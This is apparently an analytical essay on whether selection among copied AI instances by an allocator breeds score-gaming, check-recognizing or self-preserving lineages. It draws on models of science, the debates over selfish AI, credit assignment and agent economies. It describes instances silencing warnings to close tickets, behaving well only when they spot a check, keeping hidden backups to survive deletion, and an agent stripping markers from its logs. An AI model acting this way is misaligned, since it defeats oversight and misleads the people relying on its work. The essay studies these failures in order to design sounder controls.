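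An allocator could make the same mistake. Suppose honest instances score 10 and gaming instances score 12, but an audit catches each gaming instance one time in five and cuts its score for that round to zero. Gaming instances then average 9.6, so under proportional allocation they slowly disappear. Now suppose the allocator instead copies the best of ten randomly chosen instances, and 1% of the population is gaming. There is almost an 8% chance that the ten include a gaming instance that the audit missed, which would then have the top score. Gaming instances therefore get almost 8% of the new copies, despite their lower average score.

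Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it didn't increase, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since at least 1962. This fits the model, but it would also fit if scientists knowingly ran small studies because they are cheap. Smaldino and McElreath think both explanations are probably partly true, but say the evidence is too limited to settle the matter.

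### Tests and criticism of the science model

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version of the model, which Kohrt programmed from the written description without first looking at the original code. The new version reproduced all but one of the main results. The exception came from a coding error in the original, which prevented laboratories from using the replication rates they had inherited. With the error fixed, replications rose to nearly 100% of all studies, because careless replications were at first an easy way to publish, and then fell again. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath published a correction that left their conclusions unchanged.

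*Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) adds an agency that awards research grants to a simulation of competing laboratories. When the agency funded the laboratories with the most papers, false findings increased rapidly. Awarding grants purely by lottery slowed the increase but did no better in the long run, because new laboratories still descended from those that had published most. This suggests that allocating compute at random would do little good if the AI still used scores to choose which instances to copy.

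A lottery limited to laboratories with false-positive rates below 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60% compared with a pure lottery. But the funder has to know each laboratory's false-positive rate, and rigor is hard to judge in practice. In the same model, very good but imperfect peer review reduced false findings in the journals without making the laboratories more careful. Similarly, an allocator that screened out bad repairs before users saw them could improve its results for a time while still breeding instances that make bad repairs.

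In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) challenge the idea that pressure to publish must make science worse. In the original model, effort only helps a laboratory test its hypotheses more rigorously. In theirs, effort also helps it choose better hypotheses, for example by checking which ideas fit existing knowledge. In simulations where the share of true hypotheses was fixed at 1% or 25%, careful work died out. It survived when laboratories could use more effort to raise their chances of choosing a true hypothesis from 1% toward 25%.

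Careful science survived because a careful laboratory that cut back a little would test worse ideas and still reject most of them, so it would publish less. But a population of careless laboratories would stay careless, because they label almost everything true whether their ideas are good or bad. The outcome depends on where the population starts and how far careful work can lower the false-positive rate. With these hypotheses and no replication, careful science was stable only if the rate could fall to about 8% or less.

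Stewart and Plotkin's result is an exception to the fourth premise, because in their model the skills that make a laboratory useful also help it publish. The repair fleet might have stayed honest if tracing one fault properly had helped an instance close many related tickets. But an allocator would need to start with a mostly honest fleet, and gaming could still take over if a trick raised an instance's measured usefulness enough.

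All of these results come from models, and it is hard to tell how much selection has shaped real science. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, calculated what scientists would do if they set out to maximize their career success. The best strategy was to run mostly small studies with a power of 10% to 40%, and half of the published studies would then reach wrong conclusions. Selection among honest laboratories can therefore produce much the same literature as scientists deliberately pursuing career success. According to the review *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability*, it remains unclear whether such strategies significantly affect what researchers do. Tracking methods as they pass from supervisors to students over several academic generations would test selection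 more directly than counting weak studies.

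## Whether a controller's selection produces obedient or self-serving instances

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless laboratories multiplied without anyone trying to get ahead. An allocator could perhaps tolerate instances like that, which do poor work but would stop if told to. It would have a worse problem if selection also made its instances self-serving, protecting themselves and their copies against its wishes. Whether selection does this to AI is disputed, mostly on the assumption that people do the selecting.

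### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom behave differently, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. He expects self-preservation to spread in a similar way. An AI that is easy to switch off probably won't last as long as one so entangled in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance.

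He defines selfishness by its effects. A selfish agent spreads its own information, often at the expense of others. It need not intend to do this, just as a cuckoo doesn't when it lays an egg in another bird's nest. By this definition, the instance that silenced warnings was selfish, because silencing them led to more copies of it and left users with broken software.

Hendrycks argues that competition leaves people much less freedom to choose unselfish AIs than they seem to have. A company picks whatever keeps it competitive, and if it bred its agents for restraint, it would lose business to companies that didn't. He writes that nearly all industrial AI development therefore already proceeds by natural selection, even though people make the decisions.

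This answer doesn't apply to a singleton, which has no competitors and could keep slow, honest instances indefinitely if it preferred them. But Hendrycks also doubts artificial selection because it is bad at removing selfish behavior from agents that can tell what situation they are in, and this applies even to a singleton. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, yet both persist. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that people with predatory tendencies usually don't dare to express them. They escape punishment and pass the tendencies on to their children.

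### Domesticated evolution

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, but selective breeding meets them as well as evolution in the wild does. His conclusion about selfishness depends on what evolution produces when nobody is choosing. People have made many breeds of dog meek and obedient by killing the aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding, a process that met all three conditions and made the animals less selfish.

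Boudry and Friederich rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of "Darwinian spaces". It treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places each population along several dimensions, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. AI differs from a typical wild population on several of these. New versions can be complete redesigns, and developers borrow so much from one another that lines of descent become tangled. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially by choosing which variants survive.

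They don't claim directed selection is safe. Breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality. In their terms, a population is domesticated if someone else controls its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision could pose a grave danger.

They also deny that competition must ruin domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because airlines that neglect safety lose customers and pay large settlements. This is a fair answer to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but a plane crash is very hard to miss, while a user whose warning has disappeared may not know there is anything to complain about.

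Part of the disagreement is about what "selfish" means. For Boudry and Friederich, an AI is selfish in the full sense if it understands its own situation and has its continued existence as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. The instance that silences warnings has no such goal, so it is selfish only by Hendrycks' definition. Both sides could accept that a badly designed score would fill a fleet with such instances and still disagree about whether any of them would resist deletion.

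### Breeding for the ability that control depends on

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction. Their breeder scenarios correspond to domestication and their ecosystem scenarios to going feral, but they find the distinction much less reassuring.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the researchers' reasons. Farmers kept control of their animals partly because they bred them for traits that had no bearing on control, such as finer wool in sheep. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive and escape its breeders. The researchers also argue that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Evasion doesn't require intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates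 the mammals it infects. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized, absolute and complete.

The repair fleet shows how demanding that is. The coordinator deletes 900 instances a week, so if one deletion in 10,000 fails, an instance survives about every 11 weeks. When the cause is a random disk error, the next cull will almost certainly remove the survivor. But if the instance had saved a backup somewhere the coordinator doesn't look, its copies will probably save backups too, and they will survive later culls for the same reason. The coordinator makes nearly 47,000 deletions a year, and each is another chance for such an instance to survive.

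Boudry answers these objections one at a time in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026. He denies that greater cognitive ability brings a wish to escape. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay the best grandmasters without being any harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

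He is right that ability and motive are different, but chess is a very favorable example for his argument, because skill at chess gives a program no control over the computer it runs on. A repair instance gets better at understanding and changing software, which could include the software that monitors, copies and deletes it. Evasion also doesn't always need a motive, since the Avida organisms that slowed down under test had none.

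Müller and his coauthors also see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without outside evaluation. His classification seems correct, but breeding can also produce gaming. People controlled reproduction throughout, and one agent still removed the markers from its logs.

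Müller and his coauthors also object that nobody has central control over AI whose weights are public, since users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify it. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people independently bred crops and dogs to suit their own preferences. He argues that such variety makes it less likely that every AI will evolve toward the same selfish type. His argument counts against a singleton, because a single allocator has the central control that Müller and his coauthors want but applies one score everywhere. Every lineage is then under pressure to develop whatever that score happens to reward, and no other breeders select for different traits.

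Boudry concedes more about AI that has already escaped. He expects some systems to escape at some point, and he agrees that trying to stamp them out would select for hardier ones. But he compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won for good. He also expects well-behaved AI to do much of the work of hunting down escaped systems. An allocator could likewise use its well-behaved instances against the others, provided it can tell which are which. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's reply to Boudry gives reason to doubt that outward tests would be enough to do so.

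### A breeder that sees only a score

An allocator controls breeding almost completely, because every copy depends on its decision. It doesn't matter here that the breeder is an AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich consider a future in which advanced AI systems plan their own evolution, and they see no reason to think selection by those systems would be any blinder than selection by people. They even expect blind selection to become less important as intelligence grows.

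But they also quote a passage from Darwin that points the other way. Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on "the whole machinery of life". An allocator that copies by score can act on only one visible character, the score, so it also selects blindly for everything that raises the score. Darwin called part of this "unconscious selection", when people changed a breed by favoring certain animals without planning the result. In the repair fleet, the coordinator deliberately bred instances that closed tickets and, without planning to, also bred them to silence warnings.

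Boudry and Friederich come close to this problem when they discuss how little engineers understand the inner workings of AI. They note that breeders worked for centuries without knowing what genes were, and that the results sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. They conclude that such ignorance makes AI harder to control but doesn't make selection blind in the way that favors selfishness. That may be true, but the breeders who selected those potatoes for other traits still got a harmful one they weren't measuring.

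Domesticated AI can also game its score while remaining docile. Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient and helpful AI, to the point that today's systems are "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Sycophancy is gaming if it raises a user's rating by more than it helps the user. Hendrycks traces it to training that rewards an AI for saying what people believe is right, including when they are mistaken. So the dispute over domestication has little bearing on the main argument about gaming. An allocator could breed instances that never resist an order, and each of them might still tell it that the repairs are going better than they are.

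### Docile, or docile when watched

An allocator could select for obedience as well as for the score. Similarly, Müller and colleagues recommend reshaping selection pressures to work against deception. The simplest way to select for obedience is to check some instances each round and delete any that break the rules. Hendrycks warns that this may only favor instances that pass the check, and compares it to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software lowered emissions only during official tests.

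In the numbers below, a docile instance always scores 10. A disobedient instance breaks rules and scores 12 in a round without a check. If a check catches it, the allocator deletes it, which counts as a score of zero. Some disobedient instances recognize checks, behave well for those rounds and score 10. They never mistake ordinary work for a check. The table gives the disobedient instances' average scores. Under proportional allocation, any type that averages more than 10 grows relative to the docile instances.

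| Share of rounds with a check | Recognizes no checks | Recognizes half | Recognizes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 10.2 |

Checking a fifth of the time is enough to eliminate instances that disobey openly, but those that recognize half the checks still spread. Checking half the time eliminates both. Instances that recognize every check survive any amount of checking short of 100%, although checking greatly slows their spread. If the ability to recognize checks varies and copies inherit it, more checking favors the instances that recognize checks best.

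Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, but they suspect the argument is circular. An AI that schemes to protect selfish goals must already have them, so the scheming can't explain where they came from. They add that in a truly Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without provoking the designers to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Boudry attributes the deceptive output of today's models mainly to their ability to continue stories, since a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. He also thinks deception currently harms a model's prospects, because companies retrain models that show it.

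The charge of circularity applies to accounts that begin with a scheming agent, but not to the table. There, disobedience is just a habit that gets rewarded, and recognizing a check could mean only that an instance works differently on short, tidy tickets. The point about retraining is harder to answer because it depends on how much deception the companies detect. Honesty is the better strategy if they catch nearly all of it, but if they catch only the clumsy cases, retraining favors deception that is harder to detect.

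Selection can also favor really docile instances if disobedience gains little. If breaking the rules raised the score only from 10 to 10.1, and the allocator checked a fifth of the time, a disobedient instance would have to recognize 96% of the checks to score as well on average as an obedient one. Very few would manage that unless the checks were easy to spot. An allocator therefore has good reason to reduce the gain from rule-breaking as well as to look for it.

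The two precedents for a controller's selection had opposite results. Breeding made dogs docile, but punishment did not eliminate deception in people. One likely reason is that dogs are much worse than people at judging whether a lapse will have consequences. Capable AI instances are probably closer to people in this respect.

The score doesn't show whether selection is producing obedient or self-serving instances, but an experiment could. The allocator would run stored ancestors alongside their current descendants and give both groups some obvious checks and some hidden ones that look exactly like ordinary work. Suppose the ancestors broke rules in 10% of both kinds of check. If the descendants break them in 1% of both, selection has made them more obedient. If they break them in 1% of the obvious checks but still in 10% of the hidden ones, selection has only made them better at recognizing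 checks. The hidden checks are difficult to keep hidden, because once the allocator starts deleting instances that fail them, it also selects for instances that can spot them.

### Inspecting instances directly

A highly capable allocator might be able to judge instances by reading their stored weights, memories and instructions instead of by observing their behavior. Hendrycks considers this promising and suggests using neural networks to inspect other neural networks for unwanted functions. If an allocator understood its instances completely, it could act on their "whole machinery", as Darwin said nature does, and the argument's second premise would be false.

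The first obstacle is the compute that inspection requires. Suppose a thorough inspection takes ten times as much compute as an instance uses in a round. If the allocator devotes a tenth as much compute to inspection as its 1,000 instances use for repairs, it can inspect ten of them a round and needs 100 rounds to inspect the whole fleet. In the honest-and-gaming example, gaming instances were in the majority after 26 rounds. One inspection covers every exact copy, so a fleet with ten distinct lineages would take only one round. But instances that keep their own memories soon stop being exact copies, and the allocator would then have to keep judging whether each new note or tool was harmless.

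An inspector looking for dishonesty could also find nothing wrong. Hendrycks describes the biologist Robert Trivers' theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly, and mentions that 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI that believed its own exaggerations would pass a test that compared its statements with its beliefs. So would a repair instance that "regards" a closed ticket as a job done. To catch the repair instance, the inspector would mainly have to audit its work, which requires knowing what counts as a repair and checking the software.

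These obstacles shrink if the instances are much simpler than the allocator. Gaming would pose little risk to a singleton that ran thousands of small programs, each of which it could easily understand. But it has an obvious reason to want more capable instances, and the objection about breeding for cognitive ability applies here too. As the instances become more capable, each inspection takes more work and is more likely to miss something. In a large fleet, the allocator would probably delegate inspection to some of the instances.

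### Judges that belong to the population

EURISKO's rules judged one another in this way, and Miller and Drexler describe how two rules could both gain even if neither could reward itself. If one judge consistently rates a rule highly, the rule benefits by passing some of its resources back to that judge. This transfer, which they call a "kickback", gives more influence to a judge whose verdicts are already favorable, and isn't meant to change those verdicts. Miller and Drexler expected the practice to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it was common, no other strategy could displace it.

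For example, suppose two judges rate the repair instances and the allocator averages their ratings. One judge prefers long repair notes and gives a lineage that writes them 12 points. The other gives it 10, so the lineage averages 11. If the first judge's ratings carried three quarters of the weight, the average would rise to 11.5. The lineage would gain even if it used up to about 4% of its compute to cause that shift. It wouldn't need to transfer any compute to the judge. Because these instances repair software, they could fix the first judge's faults before the other's, so that the first judge completed more reviews.

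The judge in this example is honest and may not know that any instance is helping it. Rules against bribery would not prevent this, because the help doesn't change how the judge rates each instance. The instances also don't need to plan it, since a lineage that repaired one judge's software promptly for any reason would gain compute if that judge happened to like its work.

One weakness of kickbacks is that every lineage that writes long notes benefits when the judge gains influence, even if it does nothing to help. If ten lineages were helping, any one of them could stop, keep the resources it used to help, and lose very little. Kickbacks are therefore more likely when a single lineage already has most of the compute and would get most of the benefit. Even then, some of its copies could stop helping and do slightly better than the rest. Miller and Drexler didn't observe kickbacks in EURISKO,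 and they describe many of their paper's points as hypotheses to test.

The allocator could keep its judges outside the competition and never copy or reward them. But it would still have to replace them as the work changed, so it would need a way to choose better ones. Miller and Drexler note that even EURISKO's protected rules weren't exempt from evolution, because Lenat himself varied them and gave computers to the versions of the program that seemed most promising. If an allocator kept the judges whose chosen instances went on to score highest, it could end up selecting the most generous judges.

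### Waste, capture and open division

Gaming could leave a singleton in full control, hollow out its control or help to end it, and these outcomes require different things.

| Outcome | What happens | What it needs besides gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | The fleet does less useful work, but the allocator still controls it | Nothing |
| Capture | The allocator still decides, but gaming lineages shape the information or advice it relies on | Instances that report, judge or advise |
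| Open division | Lineages hold compute that the allocator can't take back and use it for their own ends | Instances that can survive without the allocator's consent |

Waste follows most directly from the argument. In the honest-and-gaming example, mean usefulness fell by 30%, and a singleton could tolerate that loss forever because it has no rivals. Hendrycks gives a mild human example. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign to get Americans to eat more cheese, while another federal agency urged them to eat less saturated fat. The government was paying to work against itself, but neither agency threatened its authority.

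Capture is harder to see, because the allocator still issues orders and the instances still obey them. Suppose the allocator asks its judges how to improve the score, and the most influential judge by then is the one that favors long notes. The allocator might add a bonus for long notes, moving its fleet even further from what it wanted. Polling the instances has a similar problem. Miller and Drexler warn that a system with "one object, one vote" would immediately fill up with useless programs created to vote. A poll of the fleet would give the most votes to the lineages with the most copies, and so to gaming lineages once they had spread. By Bostrom's definition, a captured allocator could still be a singleton, since one agency would still make the decisions, even though it would be serving aims it didn't start with.

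Gaming the measure by itself gives instances little reason to break away from the allocator. A lineage that is good at closing tickets gets its compute because the allocator counts closed tickets, and without the allocator that skill would be useless. Similarly, resembling rice helps a weed only in a field that someone weeds. The lineages that game the score best may depend most on the allocator's survival.

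For a fleet to divide openly, selection must favor a different ability, such as surviving deletion or holding on to hardware. The failed deletions in the repair fleet could create that selection, and so could the situation in Hendrycks' example, where an AI is too entangled in daily operations to switch off. The instances that game the score might also have these abilities, since an instance skilled at hiding its faults might be good at hiding a backup too. But the five premises don't imply this, and an allocator with secure control of the hardware could have a thoroughly dishonest fleet that never divided. To get from gaming to disunity, we therefore need a further premise, that instances can keep or obtain compute after the allocator has decided against them.

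### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman gives a reason to expect selection among copies to produce unity instead. He predicts "superorganisms", groups of related brain emulations whose members are each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. He argues that copying an emulation at its best moment and deleting each copy after a short task would raise productivity, because people work much worse when they are tired, bored or distracted. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would want to escape this arrangement, while members of a superorganism would accept it.

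That advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations in an open market, where wages would barely cover the cost of hardware. An allocator that rewarded output would also favor them. If a willing lineage produced three times as much per unit of compute as its rivals, proportional allocation would take it from 1% of the fleet to a majority in five rounds.

Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes that would let them accept being deleted and replaced by a copy. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, slightly more than thought the person dies. AI instances might need even less persuading, because they don't inherit an animal's fear of death. Selection for productivity could therefore make instances more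 obedient, at least in this respect, since a lineage loses nothing when the allocator deletes one copy and starts another.

But the members of a superorganism are loyal to their group, which may or may not be loyal to the allocator. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other, where the attacker would lose 90% of its population in the retaliation. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its dead with new copies. Such a lineage might have little internal conflict and be unusually dangerous to everyone else, including an allocator that was about to delete all of it. Hendrycks similarly expects kinship to lead AIs to favor one another over humans.

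Much therefore depends on how many lineages are left. Shulman thought that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, since copies of one trusted mind could staff an entire government. After three weeks, every instance in the repair fleet descended from one ancestor, so the fleet might have been very united in this sense, but its instances would have been united in silencing warnings.

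In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that unity would extend very far, because both evolution and human organizations achieve strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. Values are more alike within one brain than across a species, and within a team than across a nation. Copies that adapt to different work may drift apart in their values, and finding and correcting the differences could take substantial resources. Even copies with identical values could coordinate poorly. Hanson adds that evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making emulations more loyal still would probably make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile.

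If Hanson is right, an allocator can't count on loyalty to hold a large and varied fleet together, but it also has less to fear from a conspiracy, since lineages that game the measure would have just as much trouble staying united. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman expected from self-sacrifice, and more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. An allocator could offer its instances similar terms and pay them for each repair, whether or not they cared about its aims, though it would still need to check that the repair had been done.

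## Ways of allocating that are harder to game

Gaming takes over only if it spreads faster than the allocator corrects it, so the fifth premise depends partly on how the allocator is designed. An allocator can check more of the work, change how it gives credit, or make the number of copies an instance gets depend less on its score. Each of these helps against some kinds of gaming but has drawbacks, and several give instances something new to exploit.

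### Audits

In the honest-and-gaming example, the ratio of gaming to honest instances grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. If audits remove each gaming instance with probability *p* every round, the factor becomes 1.2 × (1 − *p*), so the ratio shrinks if *p* is above one sixth, or about 17%. If the audits also remove 2% of honest instances by mistake, *p* has to be above about 18%.

These thresholds assume proportional allocation. In the repair fleet, where the coordinator copied only the top tenth of instances, gaming instances multiplied tenfold in a round, so audits would have had to catch more than 90% of them to reduce their number.

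Suppose the allocator catches 25% of gaming instances a round, and checking an instance's work takes as much compute as doing it. If every check is accurate, the allocator has to check a quarter of its instances, which takes a fifth of the hardware. Average usefulness across all the hardware falls from 10 to 8, which is still better than the 7 that the fleet would approach without audits. But if each check took twice as much compute as the work, the average would be 6.7, which is worse than not auditing.

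The allocator can avoid most of this auditing by recording which instances were copied from which, since exact copies share the same trick. When it catches one gaming instance, it can delete the whole lineage. Suppose a gaming lineage starts with 10 instances out of 1,000, and the allocator audits 10 instances a round, chosen at random. It has about a 96% chance of catching the lineage within 11 rounds, when the lineage would still be only 7% of the fleet. But a mistaken verdict now deletes a whole honest lineage. If audits wrongly condemn 2% of honest instances, 10 audits a round will produce a false alarm about every five rounds, so the allocator should check other members of a lineage before deleting it.

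Audits can work against any kind of gaming that the auditor recognizes, but they also favor kinds that it doesn't. If the allocator catches 25% of ordinary gaming instances a round, their ratio to honest ones falls by a tenth per round. If the audits catch a variant only half as often, its ratio to honest instances grows by 5% a round. A variant that starts at 0.1% of the fleet would then pass half of the fleet in about 142 rounds. After 100 rounds it would still make up less than 12%, and the allocator could easily believe that its audits had worked.

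Audits are harder to evade when they return to old work and check whether the repairs lasted. The work is already done by then, so an instance can't change how it behaved to suit the audit. However, waiting ten rounds to check lets a small gaming lineage grow about sixfold.

### Credit for the difference an instance makes

When instances work together, the allocator also has to decide who deserves the credit. The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed paying each agent for the difference it makes:

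*credit = the group's score − the group's score without this agent*

An allocator can credit each instance with the difference between what its team produces with it and what the team would produce without it. An instance that only signs other instances' work then gets no credit, because the team would produce just as much without it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this difference the "wonderful life" reward, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

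Difference credit also discourages instances from getting in one another's way. Suppose *n* instances on a shared test server produce *n* × (12 − *n*) units in total, because they slow one another down, and an instance working elsewhere produces 1.5 units. If the instances on the server split its output equally, a tenth instance gains by joining, because it gets 2 units instead of 1.5. But the other nine would have produced 27 units without it, and the ten together produce only 20, so its difference credit is −7. If there are 12 instances in all, ten would join the server under equal splitting, for a total of 23 units, while five would join under difference credit, for a total of 45.5, the most they can produce.

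*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports simulations of a similar problem, in which each agent picks one night a week to visit a bar that can get too crowded. When agents who chose the same night split its value equally, the total value across all nights was very low and fell over time. Agents that were each rewarded with the total value found the best arrangement, but took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 when every night counted equally. Agents given difference credit learned about five times as fast in the first case and more than 30 times as fast in the second.

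*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains why such credit stays in line with the group's score. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so anything the agent does to raise its credit raises the group's score by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, which makes it easier for each agent to learn from its own credit.

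An instance can exploit this method by making others depend on it. Suppose it writes code that only it can maintain, so that the team's output would fall from 100 to 60 if it left. Its credit is now 40, although the team produces no more than before. The guarantee has failed because the instance lowered the subtracted term, which is the team's output without it. The right comparison is with a team that never had this instance, which would also have produced 100. But the allocator would have to rerun the job from the beginning to make that comparison, and the dependence might have taken months to develop.

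Researchers have recently applied similar methods to teams of language-model agents, mostly to train them rather than to decide which to copy. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits an agent with the accuracy of a completed run minus the accuracy when the agent is masked out and the rest stays the same. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method called C3, which estimates how much a message mattered by leaving it out and replaying the conversation with a fixed continuation. Keeping the rest of the run fixed keeps the compute for these comparisons manageable, but they can't show how the other agents would have managed without the missing one, so they probably wouldn't detect an instance that had made itself indispensable.

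Difference credit can be unfair to honest instances too. If two instances can each repair a fault worth 100, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide what a group earns together, handles this case better by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Whichever instance joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses this calculation to set payments between self-interested language-model agents.

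But the number of possible groups grows very quickly. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 can form more than a million. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says Shapley methods often require too much computation for this reason. Its method estimates what would have happened without an agent, often from text the system has already generated, so that agents can't get credit for their teammates' work.

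*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) claims that Shapley values divide a system's reward without credit inflation or free-riding. That claim is too strong for an allocator. The indispensable instance in the example has a Shapley value of 20 even if it would produce nothing alone. More importantly, these methods only divide the group's score, which may itself be inflated. An instance that silences warnings and closes 50 tickets raises the fleet's count by 50 and gets credit for all 50, while an honest instance gets credit for 40.

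### Scoring whole teams

The allocator could also score whole teams, as Muir did with his cages of hens, instead of dividing the credit among their members. An instance then gains nothing by taking credit from a teammate, and hindering a teammate lowers its own score.

The main weakness of dividing credit equally within a team is free-riding. Suppose nine members of a team produce 10 units each and a tenth produces nothing. Each member, including the free rider, is credited with 9 units. If the free rider uses half as much compute as each of the others, its score per unit of compute is twice theirs, and an allocator that gives out compute on that basis will favor it.

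*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a worse version of this in classifier systems, an earlier kind of learning program made of many simple rules. Several rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can gain just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action did harm.

To prevent this, the allocator can give compute to each team as a unit and copy the team intact. A free rider then multiplies at the same rate as its teammates, so it gains no advantage over them, but selection can remove it only by removing the whole team. Alternatively, the allocator can form each team from copies of one lineage. A lineage of free riders then produces nothing and disappears, but teams lose some of the benefit of combining different specialists.

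A team score is also a weaker measure of each instance's usefulness. If teams contain ten unrelated instances, their average scores vary only about a third as much as individual scores do, so it takes longer to find the best workers. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* similarly notes that learning is usually difficult when every agent in a large group receives the group's score. Rivalry can also shift from instances to teams, since teams that compete for compute have reason to hinder each other.

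### A currency that instances can't create

EURISKO's heuristics could raise their own ratings because nobody had to give anything up when a rating rose. Miller and Drexler proposed replacing ratings with money. A program would pay for processing time and other programs' help, and earn money by selling its own services. Programs could pass money to one another but not create it, so a group could grow richer only if someone outside the group paid it.

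Suppose ten instances do nothing except pay one another 5 units a round for worthless reviews. These payments cancel out. If each instance starts with 20 units and pays 1 unit a round for compute, all ten run out of units after 20 rounds, even if the allocator never notices the scheme.

Outside funders supply the money and pay only for end results. Miller and Drexler thought this would avoid the main drawback of EURISKO's protected layer, because programs that judged other programs could keep evolving too. The judging programs would act as investors, gaining money if a program they backed later earned some and losing money if it didn't.

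In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum built such an economy and called it the Hayek Machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum and Durdanovic later tested a version in which small programs bid for the right to act next on a problem. The highest bidder paid its bid to the previous winner, made its moves, and then received the next winner's bid and any reward for solving the problem.

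Suppose program A pays 2 for the first turn, B pays A 6 for the second, and C pays B 9 and then solves the problem for a reward of 10. A gains 4, B gains 3 and C gains 1. A program that took a turn without making progress could usually sell the position for no more than it had paid. The system selects among copies by profit. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits, while programs that fall below their starting capital disappear.

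The main test was a puzzle in which the economy had to rearrange colored blocks to match a target stack. It received a reward only at the end, sometimes after hundreds of programs had acted. When the programs had a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high. Without that function, the economy solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. Competing methods solved puzzles of at most eight blocks.

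Baum and Durdanovic also broke the economy's rules on purpose. Whenever programs could create money, which happened several times because of bugs in the code, they learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a tax drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. These experiments are good evidence that conserving money prevents programs from rewarding themselves and one another, but they also show that the economy is easy to break.

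The block experiments don't show that a funder is safe from gaming, because a simple check could establish whether the blocks matched the target. If the allocator pays for closed tickets, an instance that closes them by silencing warnings earns money from outside the economy. Conservation of money then helps that instance, because it can use its earnings to outbid honest instances for compute.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived the design with language-model agents. All the agents use the same model and differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. Successful agents produce variants of themselves, and new agents replace bankrupt ones, often with corrected versions of their instructions. On competition mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to an average of 43.9% across runs, and to 57.0% in the best run. A single agent without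 those limits scored 51.9%.

The results on financial research questions were better: the system averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent. Removing the auctions lowered the average to 48.0%, while removing the new agents that learned from earlier failures lowered it to 26.0%. Auctions probably helped, but on this test the way the system replaced failed agents mattered more.

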